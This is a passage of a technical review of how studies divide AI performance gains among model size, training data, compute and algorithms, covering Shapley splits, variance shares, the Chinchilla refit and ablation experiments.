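Three other studies of released models report how much different factors matter. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early study to use Shapley values. Liu and colleagues, whose results on architecture and data the previous section described, also use them. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method. None of the three divides the same quantity as Mertens and colleagues, so their percentages are not directly comparable with that study's.

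| Study | Models and benchmarks | What it divides | Measure of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, one benchmark | Variance in log-odds scores | 6ND |
| Zhang and colleagues | 72 models, 29 tasks | Accuracy of a prediction program | Size, data, FLOP and others, side by side |
| Liu and colleagues | 92 base models, 12 benchmarks | Each predicted score | Size and tokens, separately |
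| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 models, six benchmarks | Variance across models and benchmarks | Parameters |

Zhang and colleagues collected published scores and trained a neural network to fill in the missing ones, using twelve facts about each model and four about each task. To measure a factor's importance, they hid it from the trained network and recorded how much the predictions worsened, averaging over all combinations of hidden factors. Model size and training data were important, as were model family, context window (how much text a model can take in at once) and batch size. They concluded that performance predictions shouldn't rely only on the traditional scaling factors.

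This ranking is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The twelve facts include size, data, FLOP, GPU hours, carbon emissions and number of layers, which all measure scale in some way. A Shapley split divides the credit for scale among them, so each looks less important than it would alone, as happened when compute was added to size and data in the running example. Context windows have also grown over the years, so context window size probably gets some of the credit for algorithmic progress.

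Missing values are a further problem. Zhang and colleagues entered zero when a developer hadn't published a figure, and they also hid a numerical factor by setting it to zero. Hiding FLOP changes nothing for a model whose FLOP is unpublished, so a factor's measured importance depends partly on how many developers disclose it.

Liu and colleagues avoid several of these difficulties. They include only base models that a developer trained from scratch, so fine-tuned versions of the same model don't inflate the sample, and they enter size and training tokens separately. They judge factors by how well a tree-based regression predicts the scores of models it wasn't fitted to. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, guessing the median score gives an average error of 15.7 percentage points. Size and tokens reduce this to 6.0, and details of architecture and data composition reduce it further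 to 5.1. Size and tokens therefore account for 91% of the total improvement. On LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, the corresponding errors are 16.9, 9.5 and 6.9, and size and tokens account for 74%.

These percentages come from adding the factors in a single order, with scale first, so scale gets the credit for any overlap with the other factors, for example if newer designs tend to appear in models with more training data.

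Their Shapley values, in a version called SHAP, divide yet another quantity among a model's features, the gap between that model's predicted score and the average prediction. A feature can have a large value for a few unusual models and a value near zero for the rest. Unlike shares of variance, these values can be positive or negative, so Liu and colleagues could tell that more code helps with programming but too much hurts with language.

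The researchers don't claim that these patterns are causal, but they tested two of them by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of text. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% was a good compromise between language and code, much as the released models had suggested. The tests gave less clear support for the second pattern, that models trained on more web text are less truthful. By one of the two measures used, a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than one trained on 30%.

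Hardy and colleagues report that about 40% of the variation in leaderboard scores is linked to model size. This is a share of a different total from the other study's 32% for compute, because they pool each model's scores on six benchmarks. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks account for 43% of their variance. The contributor who submitted the model accounts for about 9%, its architecture for 4%, and the way it was tuned and deployed for 2%. Leaving out benchmark difficulty would raise the contributor's share to about 15%, similar to the 14–18% for developers in the other study, but most contributors are people who fine-tune someone else's model.

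They don't average over orders, because their method treats the effects of contributors, architectures and so on as random draws that are independent of each other and of model size. Under that assumption there is no overlap to divide. The assumption is doubtful because these factors can be correlated, which is also why order matters. If the contributors with the best techniques also submit the largest models, the method has no separate term for the variance that contributor and model size share. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier approach for the opposite choice, leaving out systematic differences between model families.

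The 40% also includes more than the average effect of size. Size helps much more on some benchmarks, and for some contributors and architectures, than on others. The standard deviation of its effect is 94% of the average effect. The published figures imply that the average effect provides about 9 of the 40 percentage points and this variation the other 31. (Hardy and colleagues themselves give 13.5% for the average effect, or 26% without benchmark difficulty, but those totals leave the variation out.)

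Like the 88% for GPT-4.5, the 40% depends on a choice of zero. Hardy and colleagues measure size as the logarithm of the parameter count in billions, which is zero for a model with one billion parameters. Suppose one contributor's models improve unusually fast with size, and so are ahead of other contributors' models at seven billion parameters. The calculation links that lead to size, even when all the models being compared have seven billion parameters. If size were measured relative to the average model in the sample instead, the same regression, with the same predictions, would link only about 18% of the variation to size.

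## Shapley splits of the predicted change between two models

Shapley's method can also divide the predicted gain from an old model to a new one. Using a fitted function, the analyst changes the inputs one at a time from the old model's values to the new model's, and averages each input's effect on the prediction over all possible orders. An input's share is that average divided by the total predicted gain.

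This calculation doesn't use the spread of scores across the sample. It also doesn't use the gap between a model's predicted and actual scores, so the shares sum to 100% even when the function predicts both models badly. Mertens and colleagues didn't need to average over the orders in which inputs are changed in their account of leading models, because they added up terms in log-odds. Erdil and Besiroglu did need to, as did *Algorithmic progress in language models*, because the inputs in their functions interact.

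### A fourfold and a twofold reduction

Suppose a model's predicted error is 1. Its successor is larger and has more training data, which divides the error by four, and is more efficient, which halves it again. The error falls to 1/8, a drop of 0.875.

| Order of replacement | Scaling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling first | 0.750 (86%) | 0.125 (14%) |
| Efficiency first | 0.375 (43%) | 0.500 (57%) |
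| Average | 0.563 (64%) | 0.313 (36%) |

Scaling removes three quarters of the remaining error, which is 0.75 if scaling comes first and the error is still 1, or 0.375 if it comes after efficiency has halved the error.

The order makes no difference if the change in error is measured in logarithms. Dividing the error by four lowers its log by ln 4, and dividing it by two lowers its log by ln 2, so scaling's share is ln 4 / ln 8, or 67%.

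There is a simple test for whether order matters. Add the error with both changes to the error with neither, then subtract the error with scaling alone and the error with efficiency alone:

0.125 + 1 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.375

This is the interaction between the two changes, and it equals the difference between the two figures for scaling in the table (0.750 and 0.375). If it were zero, every order would give the same split. The Shapley average gives half of it to each change. The same sum in logarithms is zero.

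The two scales nearly agree in this example, but they can differ widely for larger changes. If scaling divides the error by 1,000 and efficiency divides it by 10, scaling gets 75% on the logarithmic scale but only 55% on the plain scale. On the plain scale, whichever change comes first removes nearly all of the error, so averaging over the orders brings the shares closer to an even split. Both figures are correct, because the logarithmic scale splits the factor by which the error shrank and the plain scale splits the amount by which it fell.

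Taking logarithms can create an interaction instead of removing one. If the error is the sum of a term that depends only on model size and a term that depends only on data, size and data don't interact on the original scale but do on the log scale.

### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu built their data on a collection of 124 vision models tested on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Their function multiplies two S-shaped curves:

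accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet, a well-known 2012 model, used (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images). The year stands in for better algorithms, which can make both compute and data more effective. Because the curves are multiplied together, accuracy can't exceed either of them, so more compute can help a model short of data only up to a limit.

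An imaginary model can illustrate how the averaging works with these coefficients. It comes ten years after AlexNet and uses 100,000 times the compute and 1,000 times as many images. Its predicted accuracy is 90.5%, compared with 60.7% for AlexNet, a gain of 29.8 percentage points.

| Input replaced | Gain if first | Gain if last | Shapley share | Share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 19.4 points | 5.8 points | 43% | 41% |
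| Year (algorithms) | 20.3 points | 6.2 points | 45% | 44% |
| Data | 3.2 points | 3.9 points | 12% | 15% |

Compute and better algorithms are substitutes in this function. Each adds about 20 points to the 2012 model but only about 6 when the other is already in place. Data adds slightly more when it is added last, once compute no longer limits accuracy.

The imaginary model comes out close to Epoch AI's rough summary of the study, which credits 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The shares for real pairs vary more. Among the eleven pairs that Erdil and Besiroglu published are these:

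| Old and new model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | unchanged |
| AlexNet, ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | unchanged |
| AlexNet, ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50, ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

The study is usually cited for its ranges of 25–70% for algorithms, 30–55% for compute and 10–30% for data. These ranges show how the best estimate varies between pairs of models. They are not margins of error, which the table doesn't give for any single pair. The highest share for algorithms comes from a pair trained on the same amount of data, and the lowest from a later pair trained on different amounts. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

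They also repeated the split in log-odds, and no share moved by more than 2.5 percentage points, which suggests that the choice of scale matters little. Order still matters in log-odds, since in the imaginary example compute adds 0.95 if it comes first and 0.54 if it comes last. Both calculations use the same coefficients, so the check doesn't test them.

### Language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies the same approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It measures performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token, on three standard collections of text. The function is a scaling law (a formula for how loss falls as size and data grow) with two extra terms for the date:

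loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × years) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × years)

The first part is the error due to limited model size, and the second is the error due to limited data. Each shrinks over time even if N and D stay fixed, so a later model behaves as if it had more parameters or more data than it has. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the function by leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the rest. The version they chose has an R² of about 0.91 on the models left out.

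The table shows six of the twelve pairs, using figures from the final 2024 conference version, which differ from those in the preprint. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that read text one token at a time, and the transformer replaced them. Gopher is a large DeepMind model.

| Old and new model | Data efficiency | Data scaling | Parameter scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012), LSTM (2016) | 43.8% | 40.4% | 16.9% |
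| RNN (2012), GPT-3 | 24.4% | 26.0% | 50.2% |
| RNN (2012), Gopher | 21.7% | 24.0% | 54.8% |
| LSTM (2016), Transformer (2018) | 17.9% | 0.0% | 82.6% |
| LSTM (2016), GPT-3 | 10.3% | 20.0% | 69.9% |
| Transformer (2018), GPT-2 | 5.0% | 38.2% | 56.8% |

From these pairs, Ho and colleagues conclude that scaling provided 60–95% of the gains and algorithms 5–40%. The preprint gave the same ranges, and they matched its table. In the final table, the step from RNN to LSTM falls just outside them, with 57% for scaling and 44% for efficiency.

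The researchers left out a fourth column, for parameter efficiency, because its values were nearly always about zero. Eleven of the twelve rows sum to slightly more than 100%, so their missing values are probably slightly negative. Unlike a share of variance, a share of a gain can be negative if the function predicts that one of the changes worsened performance.

The 17.9% of the improvement in the transformer row measures two years of average progress, not the effect of the transformer itself. The function contains only the date, so any other design published that day would have the same share. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for transformers, they estimated that the design was equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

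The date also reflects improvements in training text. Ho and colleagues point out that their function can't separate better data from better algorithms, so "data efficiency" includes both.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The study estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, a result better known than its Shapley shares. At that rate, algorithms alone would account for a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so effective compute, which counts both, grew 22 billion-fold.

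Because these quantities multiply, their logarithms add, so their growth can be split without choosing an order. Physical compute then gets 58% of the growth in effective compute, which the study describes as slightly under two thirds. The Shapley split gives scaling a larger share, 79%, because it divides the improvement in loss from the 2012 RNN to Gopher. Doubling effective data and doubling parameters add equally to effective compute, but they don't lower loss equally. With the fitted exponents (α = 0.083, β = 0.030), doubling the parameters cuts the first error term by 5.6%, while doubling the data cuts the second by only 2.1%. Nearly all of the estimated algorithmic progress takes the form of more effective data, so it looks smaller when measured in loss.

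The estimate of 22,000 is very uncertain. Across the different versions of the function, the median halving time is 7.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 22.5 months compounds to a 28-fold gain, and one of 1.7 months to a gain of about 10¹⁹-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates. They also note that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and that some innovations may help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) has since tested that possibility with training experiments.

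### Correlation makes these shares imprecise

Correlations in the sample don't enter the averaging step, but they do affect how well the analyst can estimate the function.

In the running example, the coefficients are 0.6 on standardised log N and 0.2 on standardised log D. If a new model is one standard deviation ahead of an old one in both, the predicted gain is 0.8, and size provides 75% of it regardless of how strongly size and data correlate across the sample. But size's share of the explained variance falls from 90% to 55% as that correlation rises from 0 to 0.9.

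With a correlation of 0.9, however, the 75% is hard to estimate. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0% to 150% with 20 models, and from 63% to 87% with 800. Adding models narrows this interval, but no number of models would bring the share of variance back to 90%, because the correlation has changed the true value of that share.

Such estimates are difficult to make for AI progress because compute and data grew together over time. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations, writing that algorithmic improvements and scaling "have historically been introduced concurrently", which makes it hard to separate their contributions.

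The published coefficients for ImageNet show how much room this leaves. The interval for the yearly effect on C runs from 0.028 to 0.212, and the interval for the effect of compute from 0.075 to 0.229. For the imaginary ten-year successor to AlexNet, one can take opposite ends of the two intervals and leave the other coefficients alone:

| Effect of year, effect of compute | Predicted accuracy | Algorithms' share | Compute's share |
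|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028, 0.229 | 89.7% | 15% | 73% |
| 0.159, 0.154 (published estimate) | 90.5% | 45% | 43% |
| 0.212, 0.075 | 89.9% | 62% | 26% |

All three rows predict almost the same accuracy for the new model, but the credit for algorithms ranges from 15% to 62%. The outer rows are extreme, since the separate intervals for each coefficient don't show which combinations of coefficients fit the data well. Still, the real old and new models provide little evidence for choosing between the rows. The rows differ in their predictions for a model with 2012 algorithms and 2022 compute, or the reverse, and nobody trained either one. Only the first and last of the eight input combinations in the Shapley average belong to real models.

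Data scaling was the hardest part to estimate. When Erdil and Besiroglu resampled their data and fitted the function without further assumptions, about 5% of the samples gave unrealistic values for the data coefficients. Very different sets of coefficients could fit about equally well. They therefore added priors, which pull each coefficient towards zero unless the data support another value, and chose the strength of the pull by testing predictions on models left out of the fit. This removed the competing solutions, but where the data provide little evidence, the share depends partly on the prior.

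The language model study has a similar problem with its two date effects. Neither is statistically significant alone. Across resampled datasets, when one rises the other falls, so their combined effect is much better determined than the split between them. The table of pairs attributes practically all algorithmic progress to data efficiency and none to parameter efficiency, but the data don't reliably determine that split. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, writes in a later review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split. The final version of the study says the table of pairs is for illustration only.

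The results also depend on how training data is defined. The main analysis counts each token in the dataset once, however often the model trained on it. Ho and colleagues tried four alternatives based on the number of tokens a model saw during training, including repeats. These gave median halving times of 1.7 to 5.8 months, compared with 6.1 in the main analysis, and with one of them the evidence for any algorithmic progress was no longer statistically significant.

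### Hidden differences in quality make them biased

A larger sample would make the estimates more precise, but it wouldn't remove the bias that arises if compute or data is correlated with something the function leaves out. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that such a correlation is likely. Some developers have better algorithms than others at a given date, although the function treats them all as equally good, and developers decide how much data and compute to use based partly on how good their algorithms are.

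Whitfill works out the consequences for a simplified function with only data and the date. Let q be the part of a developer's algorithmic quality that the date doesn't predict, and r the correlation between log D and the date. In a large sample, his result for the estimated data exponent can be written as

estimated β = true β × [1 + Cov(ln D, q) / (Var(ln D) × (1 − r²))]

If better developers also use more data, the covariance is positive. The regression then attributes some of the gain from better algorithms to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If better developers need less data and use less, these errors are reversed.

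The factor 1 − r² also appears in the variance inflation factor, so a stronger correlation between data and date makes the coefficients less precise and, for a given covariance with hidden quality, increases any bias in them. At a correlation of 0.82, the value for the 33 mostly open models described earlier, the bias is about three times what it would be if data and date were uncorrelated.

Whitfill ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that these figures depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

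Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give some evidence about which direction is right. They put β at about 0.37, whereas the preprint on language models found about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the date effect divided by β, so Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that the rate may be about nine times too high. With the final version's β of 0.030, the same reasoning gives about twelve times. This is suggestive at best, because the experiments and the historical data differ in many ways. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and thought it more likely that their models covered a range of compute in which the two exponents are hard to tell apart. In Epoch AI's later review, however, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

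The bias matters as much for the Shapley shares as for the rate. If β is too low, data scaling gets too little of the predicted gain and the date gets too much. Averaging over orders can't correct this, because every order uses the same β.

### Later estimates

More recent work has mostly re-estimated the rate of progress, not the Shapley shares. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by about 3.5-fold a year. It estimates the effect of compute from just two model families. Ho's best guess from the available studies is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, including gains from better data and from training after a model's main run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold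 to 60-fold.

The older figures are still in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses halving times of nine months for image classifiers and 8.4 months for language models. The 8.4-month figure, with its interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, comes from the preprint. The final version's preferred estimate is 6.1 months, with a much wider interval across different functions.

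*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, which are correlated. It combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score, then measures how much the score rises with log compute within a single model family, where every model has the same training recipe. Only the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data. The paper holds the average of their slopes fixed and attributes the frontier gains that compute can't explain to algorithmic progress. These gains are about 0.30 points a year, equivalent to a sixfold annual reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score.

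Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year over the whole period, so by these figures, algorithms account for roughly 54% of the rise and compute for 46%. The contributions of compute and algorithms add on this scale, so the split doesn't require averaging over orders. Using one family's slope instead of the average gives algorithms a share between 47% (Llama 2) and 73% (Llama 3.1). Even the lowest of these shares is above the 5–40% from the language model study, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because one divides the change in a capability score from recent benchmarks and the other divides the change in loss on older collections of text.

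Measuring the slope within a family excludes differences between training recipes, but it reintroduces the problem of families whose models were all trained on the same amount of data, as Llama 2's were and Llama 3.1's very nearly were. The larger models in these families used more compute almost entirely because they had more parameters. If using more compute to increase size alone improves a model less than using the same amount of compute to increase both size and data, the slope is too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

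## Training experiments that vary one factor at a time

Developers release only the combinations of size, data and algorithms that they thought worth training. In experiments, researchers can train the missing combinations, such as a large model with little data or an old design with a lot of compute.

The usual design is a grid. The experimenter picks, say, four model sizes (N) and four token counts (D), and trains all sixteen pairs with the same recipe on the same kind of text. Every size occurs with every token count, so log N and log D are uncorrelated and the order in which they enter the regression doesn't matter. Developer and release date don't vary, so they can't explain differences in performance. The experimenter then fits a surface, a formula for performance at any N and D.

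### The Chinchilla experiments and their re-analysis

In the best-known experiment of this kind, which led to the Chinchilla model, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* describes how they trained each of a range of model sizes on four token counts spanning a factor of 16. They also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. Within a single budget, a model with more parameters (N) is trained on proportionally fewer tokens (D), so log N and log D correlate at −1 and their effects can be separated only by comparing models across budgets.

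Varying model size and token count independently isn't enough if another setting is wrong for part of the grid. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied how to divide compute between model size and data, using one token count and one learning-rate schedule for every model. For smaller token counts, they used losses from partway through the runs. A run planned to stop at that point would have done better. Hoffmann and colleagues think this made small datasets look worse than they are and contributed to the advice that a tenfold increase in compute should go into 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many tokens. They matched the schedule to the token count and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

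Their surface for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The other two terms are those of the language-model formula in the previous section, without the date effects. They add, so dividing a drop in loss between size and data doesn't require an order.

But the published coefficients were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and refitted the formula.

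| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | about 70 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | about 20 |

The original program averaged the errors over models instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. It also produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval is about fifty times wider, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) found nearly the same width after extracting the data from the figure again.

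The error matters for shares, though mostly outside the range of the experiment. Suppose size and data both increase tenfold. The two sets of coefficients divide the predicted drop in loss like this:

| Starting point | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | size 46%, data 54% | size 49%, data 51% |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | size 40%, data 60% | size 51%, data 49% |

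The first row stays within the model sizes and token counts that the experiment covered, and the fits nearly agree. The second row starts from Chinchilla, which is far beyond those ranges.

### From loss to benchmark scores

More recent experiments fit benchmark scores directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses models with various ratios of tokens to parameters and applies the Chinchilla form to the negative logarithm of accuracy. It omits the constant term E, assuming that unlimited compute would give perfect accuracy, which it concedes may be false for benchmarks with mislabelled questions. The formula closely predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. The contributions of model size and data add up on this logarithmic scale but not in percentage points, so the split of a percentage-point gain again depends on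 which factor is changed first.

Crossing model size with tokens per parameter leaves size and data correlated, because larger models get more tokens at the same ratio. If log N and the log ratio vary equally widely, log N and log D correlate at 0.71. The correlation is stronger when the ratios cover a narrower range.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar formula to the rate at which models solve GSM8K problems. The formula's five coefficients were unstable until the fit included models whose compute was within a factor of about 100 of the target model's. Even with every model included, the errors were comparatively large for the models with the most compute. A grid of low-compute models can therefore give shares that are precise for similar models but poor for frontier models.

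### Compute is still not a third factor

Hoffmann and colleagues call compute "a deterministic function" of model size and training data, so an experiment can't vary compute while holding both of the others fixed. Experimenters can set any two of the three quantities freely, and their choice of which two affects the Shapley shares.

Take the three equivalent equations for the running example, with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2 on size and data, 0.4 and 0.2 on size and compute, or −0.4 and 0.6 on data and compute. Suppose the experimenter makes one pair uncorrelated and equally variable, and lets the remaining quantity follow from the formula:

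| Pair chosen independently | Shares of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Size and data | size 90%, data 10% |
| Size and compute | size 80%, compute 20% |
| Data and compute | data 31%, compute 69% |

The surface is identical in all three designs. Data gets its largest share in the last row, although its coefficient there is negative.

Two designs partly separate compute from model size and data. One varies the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model while keeping its active parameters fixed. The other trains on the same text repeatedly, which splits D into unique tokens and tokens seen. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the second design with small models and TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The unique data ranges from 10,000 to 500 million tokens, with up to about 5,000 passes over it. Compute can then vary while size and unique data stay fixed, though size and tokens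 seen still determine it. The fitted formula has an overfitting term that rises with size and falls with unique data. Increasing model size raises this term more when unique data is scarce, so even a split of the loss now depends on the order in which the factors are changed.

### Shares depend on the range tested

With a correlation of zero, a factor's contribution to explained variance is its squared coefficient times its variance. The coefficient describes how models respond to the factor, but in an experiment the variance is whatever the experimenter chose. In the running example, widening the range of data has this effect:

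| Spread of log D, relative to the original | Size's share | Data's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 26% | 74% |

Doubling the data raises the log-odds score by the same amount in every row, and the raw coefficient on size is also unchanged. The standardised coefficient on data rises, because one standard deviation now covers a wider range of token counts. Tripling the spread on a log scale means, for instance, widening the range of token counts from tenfold to thousandfold.

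The refitted Chinchilla surface shows the same thing with realistic numbers. For nine hypothetical models, with 0.1, 1 and 10 billion parameters crossed with 25, 50 and 100 billion training tokens, model size accounts for 96% of the variance in predicted loss. If the token counts are instead 5, 50 and 500 billion, model size accounts for 63%.

An experimenter can therefore get almost any split without making a mistake. A grid is a good way to estimate the coefficients, which are worth publishing along with the ranges, but the variance shares depend on the ranges chosen for the grid. Dividing the gain from one named model to another among the factors avoids this particular problem, because the two models determine how far each factor moves.

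### Removing innovations from a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues varied the algorithm instead of size and data to find out which innovations produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. In each ablation, they replaced one component of a modern model with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The baseline was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

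| Innovation | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's main operation, not after | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a newer method of adjusting parameters, instead of SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05-fold |

They also reversed four components at once (normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule). Multiplying the separate estimates for each component gives a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T.

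An ablation measures what a component contributes when it is added last, like the last variable entered in a regression. In these experiments, those contributions add up to far more than the total because the modern components work better together, whereas for size and data in released models they add up to less than the total because the factors overlap. A Shapley split of the four components would require results for all sixteen combinations of old and new, and the published results cover only a few.

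All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. That is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold estimate on a logarithmic scale. Adding rough figures from the literature for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) raises the gain to 76-fold, which is still only 1/290 of the estimate.

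### Gains that grow with compute

The missing part might come from innovations that help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million, and fitted a curve of loss against compute to each. Loss above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9 fell with compute to the power 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times to reach 2.5 above it. By these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. The older and newer transformers had almost the same exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so the changes since 2017 seem to help about equally at every scale tested.

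They then extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Source | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues reported an earlier total of 6,930-fold in their abstract for the ICML conference. The two innovations that depend on scale account for close to 90% of the total in both versions.

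The 3.7 needs correcting because it was calculated with rounded versions of the original Chinchilla coefficients, which fit the data poorly. The refitted coefficients give 2.4. The total wouldn't change, because the 352 was calculated by dividing a larger number by the rebalancing gain, but the transformer's share of the credit would rise by about five percentage points.

### Who gets credit for a joint gain

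A gain that grows with compute is due to both the algorithm and the scale, as the two measured thresholds show. A transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach the harder threshold as the easier one. Suppose the old model is an LSTM with 1 unit of compute and the new one is a transformer with 27 units. The compute an LSTM would need to match each model is 1 unit for the old model and 27 × 29, or about 780, units for the new one. It would need 7.9 units to match a transformer with 1 unit, and 27 units to match an LSTM with 27 units.

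| Order of replacement | Transformer design | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Design first, then compute | 31% | 69% |
| Compute first, then design | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 41% | 59% |

The transformer's advantage grows from 7.9 to 29 with scale, so each factor's contribution depends on the order in which the two are changed, even in logarithms. Taking logarithms would remove this dependence only if the advantage were the same at every scale. The increase, a factor of 3.7, requires both the transformer and the additional compute. The Shapley average gives each half of it (in logarithms) because the symmetry axiom requires an equal split, not because of anything in the experiment. More data wouldn't settle the division, since all four combinations are already known, at least from the fitted curves.

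Historical estimates usually give the whole joint part to algorithms, since they attribute to the date any gain that physical compute doesn't explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, gives an example. Suppose the field switched to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up, while their advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025. The usual method would record a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though the algorithm hadn't changed.

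The size of the joint part depends on the level at which compute is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study to compare a 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the historical growth in compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the measured progress depended on the growth in compute.

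The estimated efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. They find no yearly gain relative to ordinary transformers, because they assume that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as those.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

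Those experiments all used the same text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each of seven public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each of seven public datasets from the same years, and scored the 49 resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave the same gain as a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes the same gain as a 3.7-fold increase.

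A regression with one effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explained 88% of the variance in scores at a slightly smaller budget. The researchers take this as a sign that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. They don't publish how the 88% divides between recipes and datasets. The figure is slightly inflated, because twelve effects would explain a quarter of the variance in 49 random numbers, and adjusting for this lowers it to 84%.

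Their compute multipliers suggest more interaction. If the gains were independent, the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data would be worth 12 × 3.7, or about 44, times the compute. They measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. If both separate figures start from the 2019 recipe and data, then data accounts for most of the joint gain (in logarithms) in either order, with a share of 92% when it enters first and 52% when it enters last. Its Shapley average is 72%.

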